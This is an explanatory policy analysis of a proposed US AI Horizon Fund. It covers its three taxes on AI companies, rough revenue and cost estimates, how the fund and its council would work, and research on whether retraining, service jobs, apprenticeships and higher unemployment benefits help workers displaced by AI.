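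If the tax covered Alphabet or Amazon, lawmakers would also have to decide which profits to tax. Alphabet uses AI throughout its search engine, but it earned large profits from search long before chatbots. Taxing all of its excess profit would be simple, though much of that profit has little to do with recent AI. Taxing only the AI part would require Alphabet to divide its costs and revenue between AI and everything else, giving it a strong incentive to assign the costs to AI and the revenue elsewhere. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so a tax on the whole group could let xAI's losses offset profits from rockets and satellites.

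The bill also has to specify which measure of profit to use. Companies calculate profit one way for shareholders and another way for the tax authorities, and the results can differ widely. For example, a company might earn $50 billion before equipment costs and spend $40 billion on chips. In its report to shareholders, it might spread that cost over five years, subtracting $8 billion a year and leaving a profit of $42 billion. On its tax return, it may be able to subtract the whole $40 billion at once, leaving $10 billion. If normal profit were $15 billion, the company would have $27 billion of excess profit by the first method and none by the second.

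The example is close to what happens now. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that favors higher corporate taxes, that put effective federal income tax rates at 7.9 percent of profit for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, compared with the standard rate of 21 percent. Federal tax breaks saved these four companies and Nvidia $75 billion in 2025. Ramzanali lists faster write-offs for equipment among the provisions helping to fund the AI boom. An excess-profits tax calculated from taxable income would allow the same deductions.

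Even a well-designed tax on profits would miss most of the wealth that AI has created so far. Boushey, writing for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, estimated that AI-linked companies rose in value by $27 trillion over three years. That gain belongs to shareholders, and none of Kelly's three taxes would apply to it.

The table shows which taxes each company would probably owe, assuming that the bill covers large companies and defines AI firms broadly.

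| Company | Digital advertising tax | AI-usage tax | Excess-profits tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Little | Yes, if chipmakers count |
| OpenAI | Perhaps, as its advertising grows | Yes | Not while it loses money |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Not while it loses money |
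| xAI | Perhaps, through X | Yes | Depends on how the law treats SpaceX |

### How much might the taxes raise?

Public figures allow a rough estimate of what each tax would apply to. The rates here are invented to show the scale.

*Advertising.* The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group, counted about $259 billion of online advertising revenue in the United States in 2024. If companies above the threshold receive 80 percent of that revenue and the tax applies to all of it, the base would be about $207 billion, and each percentage point of tax would raise about $2 billion a year.

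*AI usage.* Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. If a tenth of these were output, each took up four bytes, and the tax covered users everywhere, Google alone would have produced about 620 billion units a year. Other companies' output would add to the total, and limiting the tax to American users would reduce it.

*Excess profits.* Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together reported about $396 billion of profit after tax on about $1.2 trillion of shareholders' equity in their 2024 financial years (2025 for Microsoft and Nvidia, whose years end earlier). If a normal return is 10 percent of equity and all their profits count, the excess is about $275 billion.

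| Tax | Assumed base | At a low rate | At a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital advertising | $207 billion | 1 percent: $2 billion | 5 percent: $10 billion |
| AI usage (Google's text only) | 620 billion units | 0.1 cent: $0.6 billion | 1 cent: $6 billion |
| Excess profits | $275 billion | 5 percent: $14 billion | 20 percent: $55 billion |

The three taxes would raise about $16 billion a year at the low rates and $71 billion at the higher ones. Most of the money would come from excess profits, and that estimate is also the least certain. If only a fifth of the five companies' excess profits counted as AI profits, the low total would fall to about $5 billion, and the fund would need about six years of revenue to match its $30 billion advance.

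The estimate for AI usage could be much too low because it leaves out pictures and video. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, users made more than 700 million pictures in about nine days. At 2 megabytes each, that is about 16 billion units a day, nine times the estimate for Google's text. That pace may not have lasted, and smaller files would reduce the figure. But a minute of high-definition video can take up nearly 40 megabytes, as much as nine million tokens of text. A tax on bytes might therefore raise most of its money from pictures and video, although much of the concern about jobs involves office work done in text.

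All these figures assume that companies do nothing to reduce their tax. They also leave out the effect of one tax on another. A company would normally deduct its advertising and usage taxes before calculating its profit, so those taxes would reduce its excess profits tax and its ordinary income tax. For this reason, Congress's estimators usually subtract a fifth to a quarter from an excise tax's expected receipts when estimating how much it would add to total federal revenue.

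Maryland's digital advertising tax is another reason for caution. State officials expected it to raise about $250 million a year. Technology companies and business groups challenged it in court, and it raised a little over $170 million in total in its first few years.

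## What would the AI Horizon Fund pay for, and who would run it?

The AI Horizon Fund would start with a $30 billion advance on the three taxes, so that programs could begin while the tax authorities write rules and companies start counting what their models generate. But the advance won't increase the total that the programs can spend if the fund repays it in full.

### How money would enter and leave the fund

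Roll Call did not report a repayment schedule or interest rate. Repaying $30 billion over ten years would cost $3 billion a year without interest, or about $3.7 billion a year ($37 billion in all) at 4 percent interest. The fund could easily afford the higher amount if the taxes raised tens of billions a year, but if they raised only $5 billion, repayment would take nearly three-quarters of the revenue.

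The Treasury would bear the loss if the fund could not repay. Congress has been lenient in such cases. In 2008 it gave the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund about $6.5 billion to reduce its debt, so general taxpayers paid for part of a program that coal companies were supposed to finance.

In his announcement, Senator Mark Kelly calls the AI Horizon Fund a "dedicated federal trust fund", so the taxes would probably reach it the way the gasoline tax reaches the Highway Trust Fund. Fuel companies pay the gasoline tax to the Internal Revenue Service. The Treasury credits the estimated receipts to the Highway Trust Fund, corrects the amount later, and holds any unspent balance in government bonds.

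Some federal trust funds can spend money without a yearly vote in Congress, while others can't. Social Security pays benefits automatically, but Congress decides every year how much to spend from the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund, which receives a tax on cargo. For years Congress spent less than the tax brought in, and the unspent balance grew to more than $9 billion while ports waited for dredging.

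Kelly's 2025 roadmap favored automatic spending. Roll Call did not report whether the bill does the same for every program, but the higher unemployment benefits would almost have to be automatic, because a state can't promise a laid-off worker 75 percent of her wages if the money depends on a budget vote months later. Grants for training or service jobs could be funded either way. Automatic spending can still be cut, as it was in 2013, when across-the-board budget cuts reduced federal emergency unemployment benefits.

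### What could the council decide?

Roll Call reported that a council of AI experts would "oversee" the fund, but not whether the council would choose which projects receive money or only review an agency's choices. It also did not report the council's size or who would appoint its members.

The council's powers depend partly on who appoints it. Under the Constitution, the president must appoint officials with significant federal authority, usually with the Senate's consent, unless Congress lets a court or department head appoint them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which stopped congressional leaders from appointing members of an agency that enforced the law. If Kelly's bill let House and Senate leaders pick the council, the council could give advice but not award grants. If the president picked the members, the council could have more power, but an administration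 opposed to the program could fill it with skeptics.

In either case the council would have little influence over unemployment benefits. Once a law sets the benefit at 75 percent of wages, the cost depends on how many people lose their jobs and what they earned. The council's choices would mostly concern the money left for training, service jobs and small business.

Supporters expect the council, or some other part of the bill, to give workers a voice. In Senator Mark Kelly's collection of statements, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, praised the bill for creating the fund and "bringing labor and workers to the table". Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, said the bill would ensure "consistent monitoring of AI advancements". That work would suit a council of experts.

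The groups that Roll Call lists as sources of council members are also likely to want the fund's money. Universities and community colleges sell training, and unions help run apprenticeships. Arizona State University's president said in the same collection that his university was committed to helping "drive the education and workforce approaches" in the bill. The council should include people who run training programs because they know a lot about them, but if it awards grants, members should have no part in decisions about their own institutions. Roll Call's list, which may be incomplete, does not include employers, who would have to hire the trainees.

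### Service jobs, training and small business

Neither Roll Call nor the supporters' statements give a budget for any of these programs or name the agency that would run it. The table shows who each program appears to serve and who runs the closest existing program.

| Program | People it appears to serve | Who runs similar programs now |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service jobs | People entering or changing careers | AmeriCorps, the federal national service agency |
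| Apprenticeships and training | Apprentices, new workers and existing workers | Department of Labor and the states |
| AI literacy | Workers and students | Departments of Labor and Education |
| Small-business support | Entrepreneurs and small firms | Small Business Administration |
| Higher unemployment benefits | People who qualify for unemployment insurance | State agencies, supervised by the Department of Labor |

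*Paid service jobs.* According to the bill text quoted by Roll Call, these jobs would lead to careers in which people use their own judgment and deal with others in person. Home care, child care, nursing assistance and classroom support fit that description. Medicine and some other well-paid professions do too, but they require years of study that a service job could not replace. The Reverend Al Sharpton, president of the civil rights group National Action Network, described the program as "paid work that carries a credential". For example, a participant might spend a year helping in a clinic and finish with a nursing assistant's certificate.

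Because this is a grant program, most participants would probably work for a charity, school district or local government that had won a grant. Gene Sperling, the former economic adviser, called Kelly's proposal a "major expansion" of national service. Suppose a job pays $20 an hour, or $41,600 a year, and payroll taxes, training and supervision bring the cost to $55,000. A billion dollars would then pay for about 18,000 jobs for a year, and 100,000 jobs would cost $5.5 billion, about four times AmeriCorps's 2024 budget of around $1.3 billion.

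The pay for service jobs would have to fit with the bill's unemployment benefits, which could be higher for some workers. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $750 a week while unemployed, equal to $18.75 an hour for full-time work. Half of home health and personal care aides earned less than about $17 an hour in 2024, and a service job at that wage would pay this worker less than benefits. States require people on unemployment insurance to accept suitable work, but they usually let them turn down jobs that pay much less than their old ones, at least at first. A graduate who did not qualify for benefits would find the same job more attractive.

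*Apprenticeships and training.* In a registered apprenticeship, the employer hires the apprentice from the start and pays a wage that rises with skill. A typical program combines at least 2,000 hours of work with about 144 hours of classes a year. Because the employer pays the wage, government money can go toward classes or instructors, or subsidize small employers that take on apprentices.

Lewis said the bill would help existing workers as well as new ones. This suggests that a bookkeeper, say, could get training while her employer was introducing AI, without losing her job first. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, made the same point in the collection, praising protections that come "before the disruption hits". Helping people early makes the program harder to limit, because almost every office worker could claim that AI may change her job. At $5,000 a person, a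 billion dollars would train 200,000 people, about one in 850 members of the American labor force.

The main federal training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, gave states about $2.9 billion in 2024 for adults, young people and laid-off workers. If the AI Horizon Fund sent money through the same local offices, it could start quickly, but it would be affected by any problems they have. A separate system could specialize in AI, but it would start more slowly and duplicate some existing work.

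*AI literacy* usually means knowing what AI tools can do, how to use them and how to check their output for mistakes. It costs less to teach than a new trade. The Department of Labor told states in August 2025 that they could already use federal training grants for it, so the bill's main contribution would be more money. Michael Crow of Arizona State University listed "postsecondary education" among the subjects the bill addresses, which could mean support for college courses as well as short workshops.

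*Small business.* Roll Call did not say whether this support would be loans, grants or advice. Some people who lose office jobs will try to work for themselves. Ordinary unemployment rules discourage this, because a person who spends all day starting a company may no longer count as available for work and can lose her benefits. A few states, including New York and Oregon, run self-employment programs that let some people keep their benefits while they start a business. If the fund paid for more of these programs, the bill's higher benefits would help people get through the first months without customers.

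*Tribal governments.* Lewis said the bill would give "the tribal workforce" access to training and work but did not mention money reserved for tribes. Under the existing training law, the Department of Labor gives about $60 million a year directly to tribes and Native American organizations, which choose how to use it. If the AI Horizon Fund sent all its training money through the states, tribal members could take part, but tribal governments would have to ask state officials for a share.

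The fund could also pay for things outside this list, because the bill gives it the further purpose of "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". That broad wording could cover counseling for laid-off workers or help for a town that has lost its main employer. But a purpose clause normally guides spending on the programs in a law and does not create new ones, so what else the fund could pay for depends on the rest of the bill.

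### What would change for an unemployed worker?

States now calculate unemployment benefits from the wages that employers report every three months. Each state applies its own formula and then a maximum, which often affects the benefit more than the formula does.

A worker who earned $1,000 a week all year made $13,000 in each quarter. Arizona's formula sets the weekly benefit at 4 percent of wages in the highest quarter, which would be $520. But Arizona caps the benefit at $320 a week, so the worker gets 32 percent of the old wage for up to 24 weeks, or 26 when the state's unemployment rate is high. New Jersey pays 60 percent of the previous weekly wage, up to about $900, so the same worker gets $600 a week for up to 26 weeks.

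| | Weekly benefit | Maximum weeks | Total if unemployed throughout | Gain under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 12 | $3,300 | $16,200 |
| Arizona | $320 | 24 | $7,680 | $11,820 |
| Washington State | $500 | 26 | $13,000 | $6,500 |
| New Jersey | $600 | 26 | $15,600 | $3,900 |
| Kelly's bill | $750 | 26 | $19,500 | |

The figures for Florida and Arizona apply when unemployment is low. The last column assumes that the bill would require every state to pay for 26 weeks, as Roll Call's phrase "a minimum of 75 percent wage replacement for 26 weeks" suggests.

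The bill would replace slightly more than 75 percent of a worker's take-home pay. Workers pay 7.65 percent in Social Security and Medicare taxes on their wages, but not on unemployment benefits. After those taxes, the $1,000 wage comes to about $924, and $750 is 81 percent of that. Federal income tax applies to both wages and benefits.

#### Is there a maximum?

Roll Call mentioned no upper limit on the new benefit. Without one, a software engineer who had earned $4,000 a week would receive $3,000 a week, or $78,000 over 26 weeks. The program now pays the same engineer $320 a week in Arizona. Such a large benefit could be hard to defend, since the engineer is more likely than a receptionist to have savings.

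One solution would be to limit the federal part of the benefit. In July 2020, Senate Republicans proposed replacing 70 percent of lost wages, with no more than $500 a week in federal money on top of the state benefit. If Kelly's bill had that limit, the worker who earned $1,000 a week would still receive the full $750 in all four states in the table, because even in Florida the federal part would be only $475. The engineer in Arizona would get $820 instead of $3,000.

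Earlier in 2020, Congress had added a flat $600 to everyone's weekly unemployment benefit, largely because many states' old computer systems could not quickly calculate a different supplement for each person. As a result, many low-paid workers received more on unemployment than they had earned at work. Paying a percentage of past wages avoids that problem, but state agencies would need time to prepare for it.

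They would also need to define the previous wage. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week but worked only half the year. If the law averaged her pay over the whole year, her wage would be $500 a week, and 75 percent of that is $375. If it used her highest-paid quarter, as Arizona does, she would get $750.

#### Would workers have to prove that AI took their jobs?

Roll Call mentioned no such requirement, and the supporters' descriptions differ. Sharpton spoke of an obligation to workers "that technology displaces", but also described a stronger safety net for people who lose work "through no fault of their own". The second phrase is the usual test for unemployment insurance, and it covers someone whose restaurant closed as well as someone replaced by a chatbot.

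Under the older Trade Adjustment Assistance program, workers, or a union or employer acting for them, had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. Imports leave customs records, but evidence that AI caused layoffs would often be inside the company and could be ambiguous. If a firm introduces a chatbot, loses a big customer and lays off ten people in the same month, nobody can say exactly which of them AI replaced. Companies might also deny AI's role to protect their reputations, or exaggerate it to impress investors.

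Paying everyone avoids these disputes and gets money to people sooner, but it means an AI tax would pay for unemployment of every kind. It would also miss some people whom AI harms. Freelance translators and illustrators, for example, usually cannot claim unemployment insurance because they have no employer, and nothing in Roll Call's summary would change that.

#### How would the money reach people?

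The worker would presumably apply to the same state office as now. The state would pay the total, and the fund would reimburse it for the part above the usual state benefit. Congress used a similar arrangement for the extra payments in 2020.

For the $1,000 worker, the fund would then contribute $475 a week in Florida but $150 in New Jersey. States that pay the least would get the most help, and they would have a reason to cut their benefits further, because the fund would make up the difference and local employers would pay lower taxes. The 2020 law prevented this by barring participating states from reducing their benefit formulas, and Kelly's bill would need a similar rule.

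Congress could instead make states pay the higher benefit themselves. Employers owe a federal unemployment tax of 6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $420, but they normally get $378 of it back as a credit if their state's system meets federal standards. Adding the 75 percent minimum to those standards would strongly pressure every state to adopt it. But local employers would then pay for the higher benefit, which would defeat the purpose of taxing technology companies.

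### What would the higher benefits cost?

In an ordinary year, about five million people start receiving unemployment benefits and collect them for an average of about 15 weeks, which makes 75 million weekly payments. The average payment is around $460. If the average recipient used to earn $1,100 a week, 75 percent of that would be $825, or $365 more than the current payment. Multiplying that increase by 75 million payments gives a rough estimate of $27 billion a year.

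Longer benefits in states such as Florida would add to this. If 300,000 people a year collected $825 a week for another seven weeks, the extra cost would be about $1.7 billion.

In 2009, the worst year of the Great Recession for new claims, about 14 million people started receiving benefits. If the same number started now and collected for 18 weeks on average, the increase would cost about $92 billion. It would cost nearly the same if 12 million people were unemployed, as Kelly has warned, and 40 percent of them were receiving benefits at any one time.

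The program would be much smaller if it were strictly limited to workers who lost their jobs because of AI. Employers attributed about 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Even if all of those workers collected benefits for the full 26 weeks, the increase would cost about half a billion dollars.

| Situation | Recipients | Average weeks | Cost of the increase | Share of the $30 billion |
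|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related layoffs only, 2025 | 55,000 | 26 | $0.5 billion | 2 percent |
| Ordinary year, all recipients | 5 million | 15 | $27 billion | 91 percent |
| Recession like 2009, all recipients | 14 million | 18 | $92 billion | 307 percent |

If everyone on unemployment insurance received the increase, the starting money would last about a year in normal times and about four months in a severe recession, with nothing left for training or service jobs. A limit on benefits for high earners would reduce the cost, but higher benefits would probably lead more people to apply and some to take longer to find work. Each 10 percent rise in the number of weekly payments would cost about $6 billion more. The states would pay more than half of that, because they would still owe their usual part of each payment.

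The fund would have particular trouble in an ordinary recession, when advertising and profits fall as claims rise. States face the same problem, and about 35 of them borrowed from the federal government after the 2008 financial crisis. The AI Horizon Fund would need either large reserves or permission to borrow again. Without either, grants for training and service jobs would shrink just when more people wanted them, if the law guarantees unemployment benefits and leaves the other programs to share what remains.

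The taxes would be better suited to a downturn caused by AI. If AI put millions of people out of work while the companies selling it grew richer, revenue from the usage and excess-profits taxes would rise along with the claims.

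## Would these programs help workers displaced by AI?

So far, AI appears to have kept young people from getting jobs more than it has pushed experienced workers out of them. The bill's most expensive program, higher unemployment benefits, would help only people who have lost a job, not young people who were never hired.

### How much displacement is there?

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.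 The economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. These young workers therefore held 19 percent fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than they would have if employment there had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

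Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by laying off more of them. After 2022, young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI became less likely to leave their jobs, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as it did among those with little exposure. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

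When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google attributed the gap to interest rates rather than AI, according to Fortune (2026). The August 2026 version tests this and other explanations by comparing young workers in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap between most and least exposed occupations |
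|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half, and the estimate in the last row is too imprecise to rule out zero. Something other than AI may have hurt occupations that employ graduates. Or language models may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The economists describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. They also found a smaller gap in national surveys than in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

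Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true because headcount responds slowly to hiring. If ten people leave a firm of 100 each year and it replaces only eight, its hiring falls by 20 percent and its headcount by 2 percent. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, the news site Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the market for young workers was weak generally. In the American payroll data, by contrast, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew.

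AI therefore probably explains some of the fall in young people's hiring in the United States, but less than the full 19 percent. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. The French Treasury cautions that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

AI may displace more workers. Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The bill would partly insure against this, so its programs need to work for middle-aged office workers as well as recent graduates.

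### Does retraining raise earnings?

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25 percent less than expected years later. For someone who earned $1,000 a week, that is a loss of $13,000 a year. A training program that raised earnings by a few hundred dollars a year would make up little of that loss.

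The largest trial of ordinary federal job training, known as the Gold Standard evaluation, had discouraging results. It tested the Workforce Investment Act, the predecessor of the current training law. Researchers at Mathematica, a policy research firm, randomly assigned about 36,000 jobseekers in 28 local areas to one of three levels of help: basic services such as job listings, those services plus one-on-one help from staff, or both plus access to money for training. Fortson, Rotz, Burkander and colleagues reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017) that help from staff raised earnings by roughly 7 to 20 percent over 30 months, depending on the measure, but access to training money added no detectable gain.

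That result does not prove that training is useless. Many people without access to the money found training elsewhere, so the share who trained differed by only about ten percentage points between the groups. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a course that may last a year. But there is similar evidence for laid-off workers in particular. *Does Federally-Funded Job Training Work?* (Andersson, Holzer, Lane and colleagues, 2013) compared trained and untrained participants in two states and found moderate gains for disadvantaged adults but none for dislocated workers.

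Two studies disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program Kelly wanted to improve on in 2025, raised workers' earnings. Schochet, D'Amico, Berk and colleagues, in Mathematica's *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012), matched participants with similar people on unemployment insurance. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found that workers who gained access to the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained.

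Hyman's method was better suited to the question. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved petitions more readily than others. Hyman compared workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones, and it was largely luck which kind they got. Mathematica's matching could not fully account for people who enter retraining because their prospects are unusually bad. Mathematica also tracked workers for only four years, when participants had only recently finished their courses. Still, the annual gain in Hyman's study had disappeared by the tenth year, so retraining helped workers only temporarily.

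Training works better when it prepares people for particular jobs that employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that train people for one industry, such as health care or information technology. The programs raised earnings by about 11 to 40 percent, mainly by getting participants into better-paid occupations, and in several programs the gains lasted for years. Participants in Project QUEST, a San Antonio program that trained people mostly for health care, were still earning about $5,000 a year more than the control group after nine years.

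These programs screen applicants carefully. In one trial, WorkAdvance, providers checked applicants' reading, mathematics and motivation, and enrolled only about one in five. The participants were also low-wage workers, for whom a job at $20 an hour was an improvement. A bookkeeper who used to earn $30 an hour might take the same course, get the same job and still be much worse off than before.

Laid-off workers may do better at a community college, depending on what they study. In a 2005 study of displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan estimated that a year of technical, mathematics or science courses raised later earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Less technical courses raised earnings little or not at all. How much the bill's training money achieves will depend heavily on whether the bill restricts it to courses with a record of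 placing people in good jobs. Paying for staff who help people choose a course and look for work would also be sensible, since that part of the Gold Standard trial succeeded.

### Do paid service and apprenticeships lead to careers?

The evidence on paid service is thinner. *Inside National Service* (2009), a study of AmeriCorps by Frumkin, Jastrzab, Vaaler and colleagues, found that members became more likely to choose careers in public service, which is close to the purpose of Kelly's service jobs. But members had chosen to join, so many were presumably already inclined toward public service, and the comparison group could only partly correct for that.

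The most informative study on earnings may be one of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which paid unemployed young men to plant trees and build parks during the Depression. In *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, Aizer, Early, Eli and colleagues linked enrollees' records to later census, Social Security and death records. Men who served longer lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes, but soon after leaving they were no more likely to have a job and had no higher wages. The lifetime gains probably came partly from better food and health care for very poor men, who gained weight and height during their service. A jobless accounting graduate in 2027 is unlikely to get the same physical benefits from a year of service.

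The earnings results from modern trials of paid work for young people are not very encouraging either. *The Effects of Youth Employment* (2016), by Gelber, Isen and Kessler, compared winners and losers of the lottery for places in New York City's summer jobs program. Winners earned more during the summer and slightly less over the next three years. They were also less likely to go to prison or die young. But a teenager's summer job lasts only weeks and usually leads to no credential, while Kelly's jobs are supposed to lead into an occupation.

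The payroll study provides a good argument for these jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but complements the practical knowledge that workers gain through experience. If employers stop giving beginners that experience, a public program could provide some of it. But practical knowledge is often specific to an occupation. A year as a classroom aide teaches someone how to calm an upset child, which is valuable for a future teacher but does little for a future lawyer or engineer.

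Apprenticeships have better results. In a 2012 Mathematica study of registered apprenticeship in ten states, Reed, Liu, Kleinman and colleagues estimated that participants earned about $6,600 a year more than comparable nonparticipants six years after enrolling, and about $5,800 more after nine years. They inferred the effect partly from how long people stayed in their programs, not from a randomized trial, and those who stay may be more capable or determined than those who quit. Fewer than half of registered apprentices complete their programs.

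Most of the apprentices in that study were men in trades such as construction, so it is unclear how far an office worker would benefit. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by the economists Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, who found about 6.1 million American workers with both high exposure to AI and a poor ability to adapt to losing a job, judging by their savings, age, skills and local job market. Most had clerical or administrative jobs, and 86 percent were women. Few 55-year-old secretaries train as electricians, and apprentices typically start on about half of a qualified worker's wage. The bill would help this group more if it paid for apprenticeships in fields like health care and public administration, where more of them might apply.

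### What do higher unemployment benefits buy?

Unemployment benefits help people even if they don't improve anyone's career. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), used bank records to show that families cut their spending by about 6 percent when a worker lost a job, and by another 12 percent when benefits ran out. Families could have predicted when benefits would end, so the second drop suggests that many had too little money to prepare for it. Raising benefits to 75 percent of wages would reduce the first drop, and a 26-week minimum would postpone the second in states such as Florida, where benefits end much earlier.

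The drawback of higher unemployment benefits is that people take longer to find work, partly because they can be more selective. Card, Johnston, Leung and colleagues (2015) measured this in Missouri by comparing workers with similar past earnings on either side of the point where benefits reach the state maximum and stop rising. Before the Great Recession, a 10 percent higher benefit lengthened the time people spent on unemployment insurance by about 3.5 percent. During the recession and its aftermath, the increase was 6.5 to 9 percent.

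Kelly's increase would be far larger than 10 percent. The average recipient in the previous section's estimate would get $825 a week instead of $460. Based on the lower Missouri figure, the average time on benefits would rise from 15 weeks to about 18, adding roughly $14 billion a year to the cost, with the states again paying more than half. The higher Missouri figures imply 22 to 25 weeks. The exact numbers are very uncertain because the Missouri study measured much smaller changes, but they show that longer job searches could be a major expense.

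The pandemic supplements, at first $600 a week and later $300, tested increases of the relevant size. Ganong, Greig, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, used bank data to track recipients and found large effects on spending and small effects on job finding. They estimated that even the $600 supplement reduced total employment by less than 1 percent.

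*Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (2022), by Coombs, Dube, Jahnke and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion by studying benefit cuts. Twenty-two states ended pandemic benefits early, in June 2021, and the paper compared recipients there with recipients in states that kept them. The early cutoff reduced the share receiving benefits by 35 percentage points but raised employment by only 4.4 points. On average, recipients lost $278 a week in benefits, gained $14 in earnings, and cut their spending by $145.

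These results support a temporary increase in a crisis more strongly than a permanent one. The supplements had an end date, so a worker who turned down a job in 2020 risked having neither work nor extra money a few months later. Jobs were also scarce early in the pandemic, and many recipients were waiting for their old employer to call them back. In an ordinary year with plenty of openings, the effect of Kelly's permanent minimum would probably be closer to the Missouri estimate.

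The evidence on whether a longer search leads to a better job is slight and contradictory. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber (2017) found that nine extra weeks of benefits raised Austrian workers' wages in their next jobs by half a percent, while Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2016) found that longer benefits slightly lowered German workers' wages in theirs.

For workers whose occupation is shrinking, the stronger case for benefits is that they provide income during retraining. States generally have to let people in approved training collect benefits without looking for work. Twenty-six weeks at 75 percent of their old wage would cover many of the short courses in the trials that Katz and colleagues reviewed, but not a nursing degree. Trade Adjustment Assistance could pay income support for up to 130 weeks. If Kelly wants people to move into skilled care work, 26 weeks may be too short for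 those in longer courses.

### Training for jobs that AI reaches next

A serious concern with some of the best programs is that the jobs they train workers for may not last. Year Up, one of the programs in Katz and colleagues' review, gives low-income people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and a six-month internship. In its randomized trial, participants later earned about $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than the control group. But Year Up trained them for work such as computer support, financial operations and customer service, which are now among the occupations most exposed to AI.

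The program cost about $28,000 per person, so the gain in earnings took nearly four years to match the cost. If AI took over the new job after three years, the program would have cost more than it returned. Cheap, short courses carry less of this risk, and so does training in skills that many employers use.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used 1.6 million records of federal job training from 2012 to 2023 to compare people who trained with similar people who received only help with their job search. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25 percent less than other workers. Among these exposed workers, those who aimed for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. Most of the records predate ChatGPT, and the gains were concentrated in recent years when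 employers were short of workers, so training might help less when jobs are scarce. Still, this early evidence suggests caution about training every displaced worker to use AI.

Kelly's service jobs address this problem most directly because the bill aims them at work that relies on human judgment, trust and physical presence. Apprenticeships provide a different safeguard, since an employer who must pay an apprentice for several years has a reason to consider whether the job will last, while a college can fill a course even if its graduates don't find work. The AI literacy program is the most vulnerable because instructions for using this year's tools may be out of date next year. The fund's council could use statistics like those the AI DATA Act would collect to move money away from declining occupations, if the bill gives it that power.

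Even safe occupations can absorb only so many people. If a million former office workers trained as care aides, they would compete with existing aides and could push down already low wages. Crépon, Duflo, Gurgand and colleagues (2013) measured such competition in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, an experiment that offered young, educated jobseekers help finding work in 235 French labor markets. Participants were more likely to have stable jobs after eight months, but the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of other young people, especially in weak labor markets. Programs that create jobs, as Kelly's service grants would, avoid some of this problem while the funding lasts.

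### Workers who never got hired

Graduates who cannot find a first job do not qualify for unemployment insurance, so a higher benefit would not help them. If employers adjust to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as the American and French studies suggest, most of the people affected so far would get nothing from what is likely to be the bill's largest expense.

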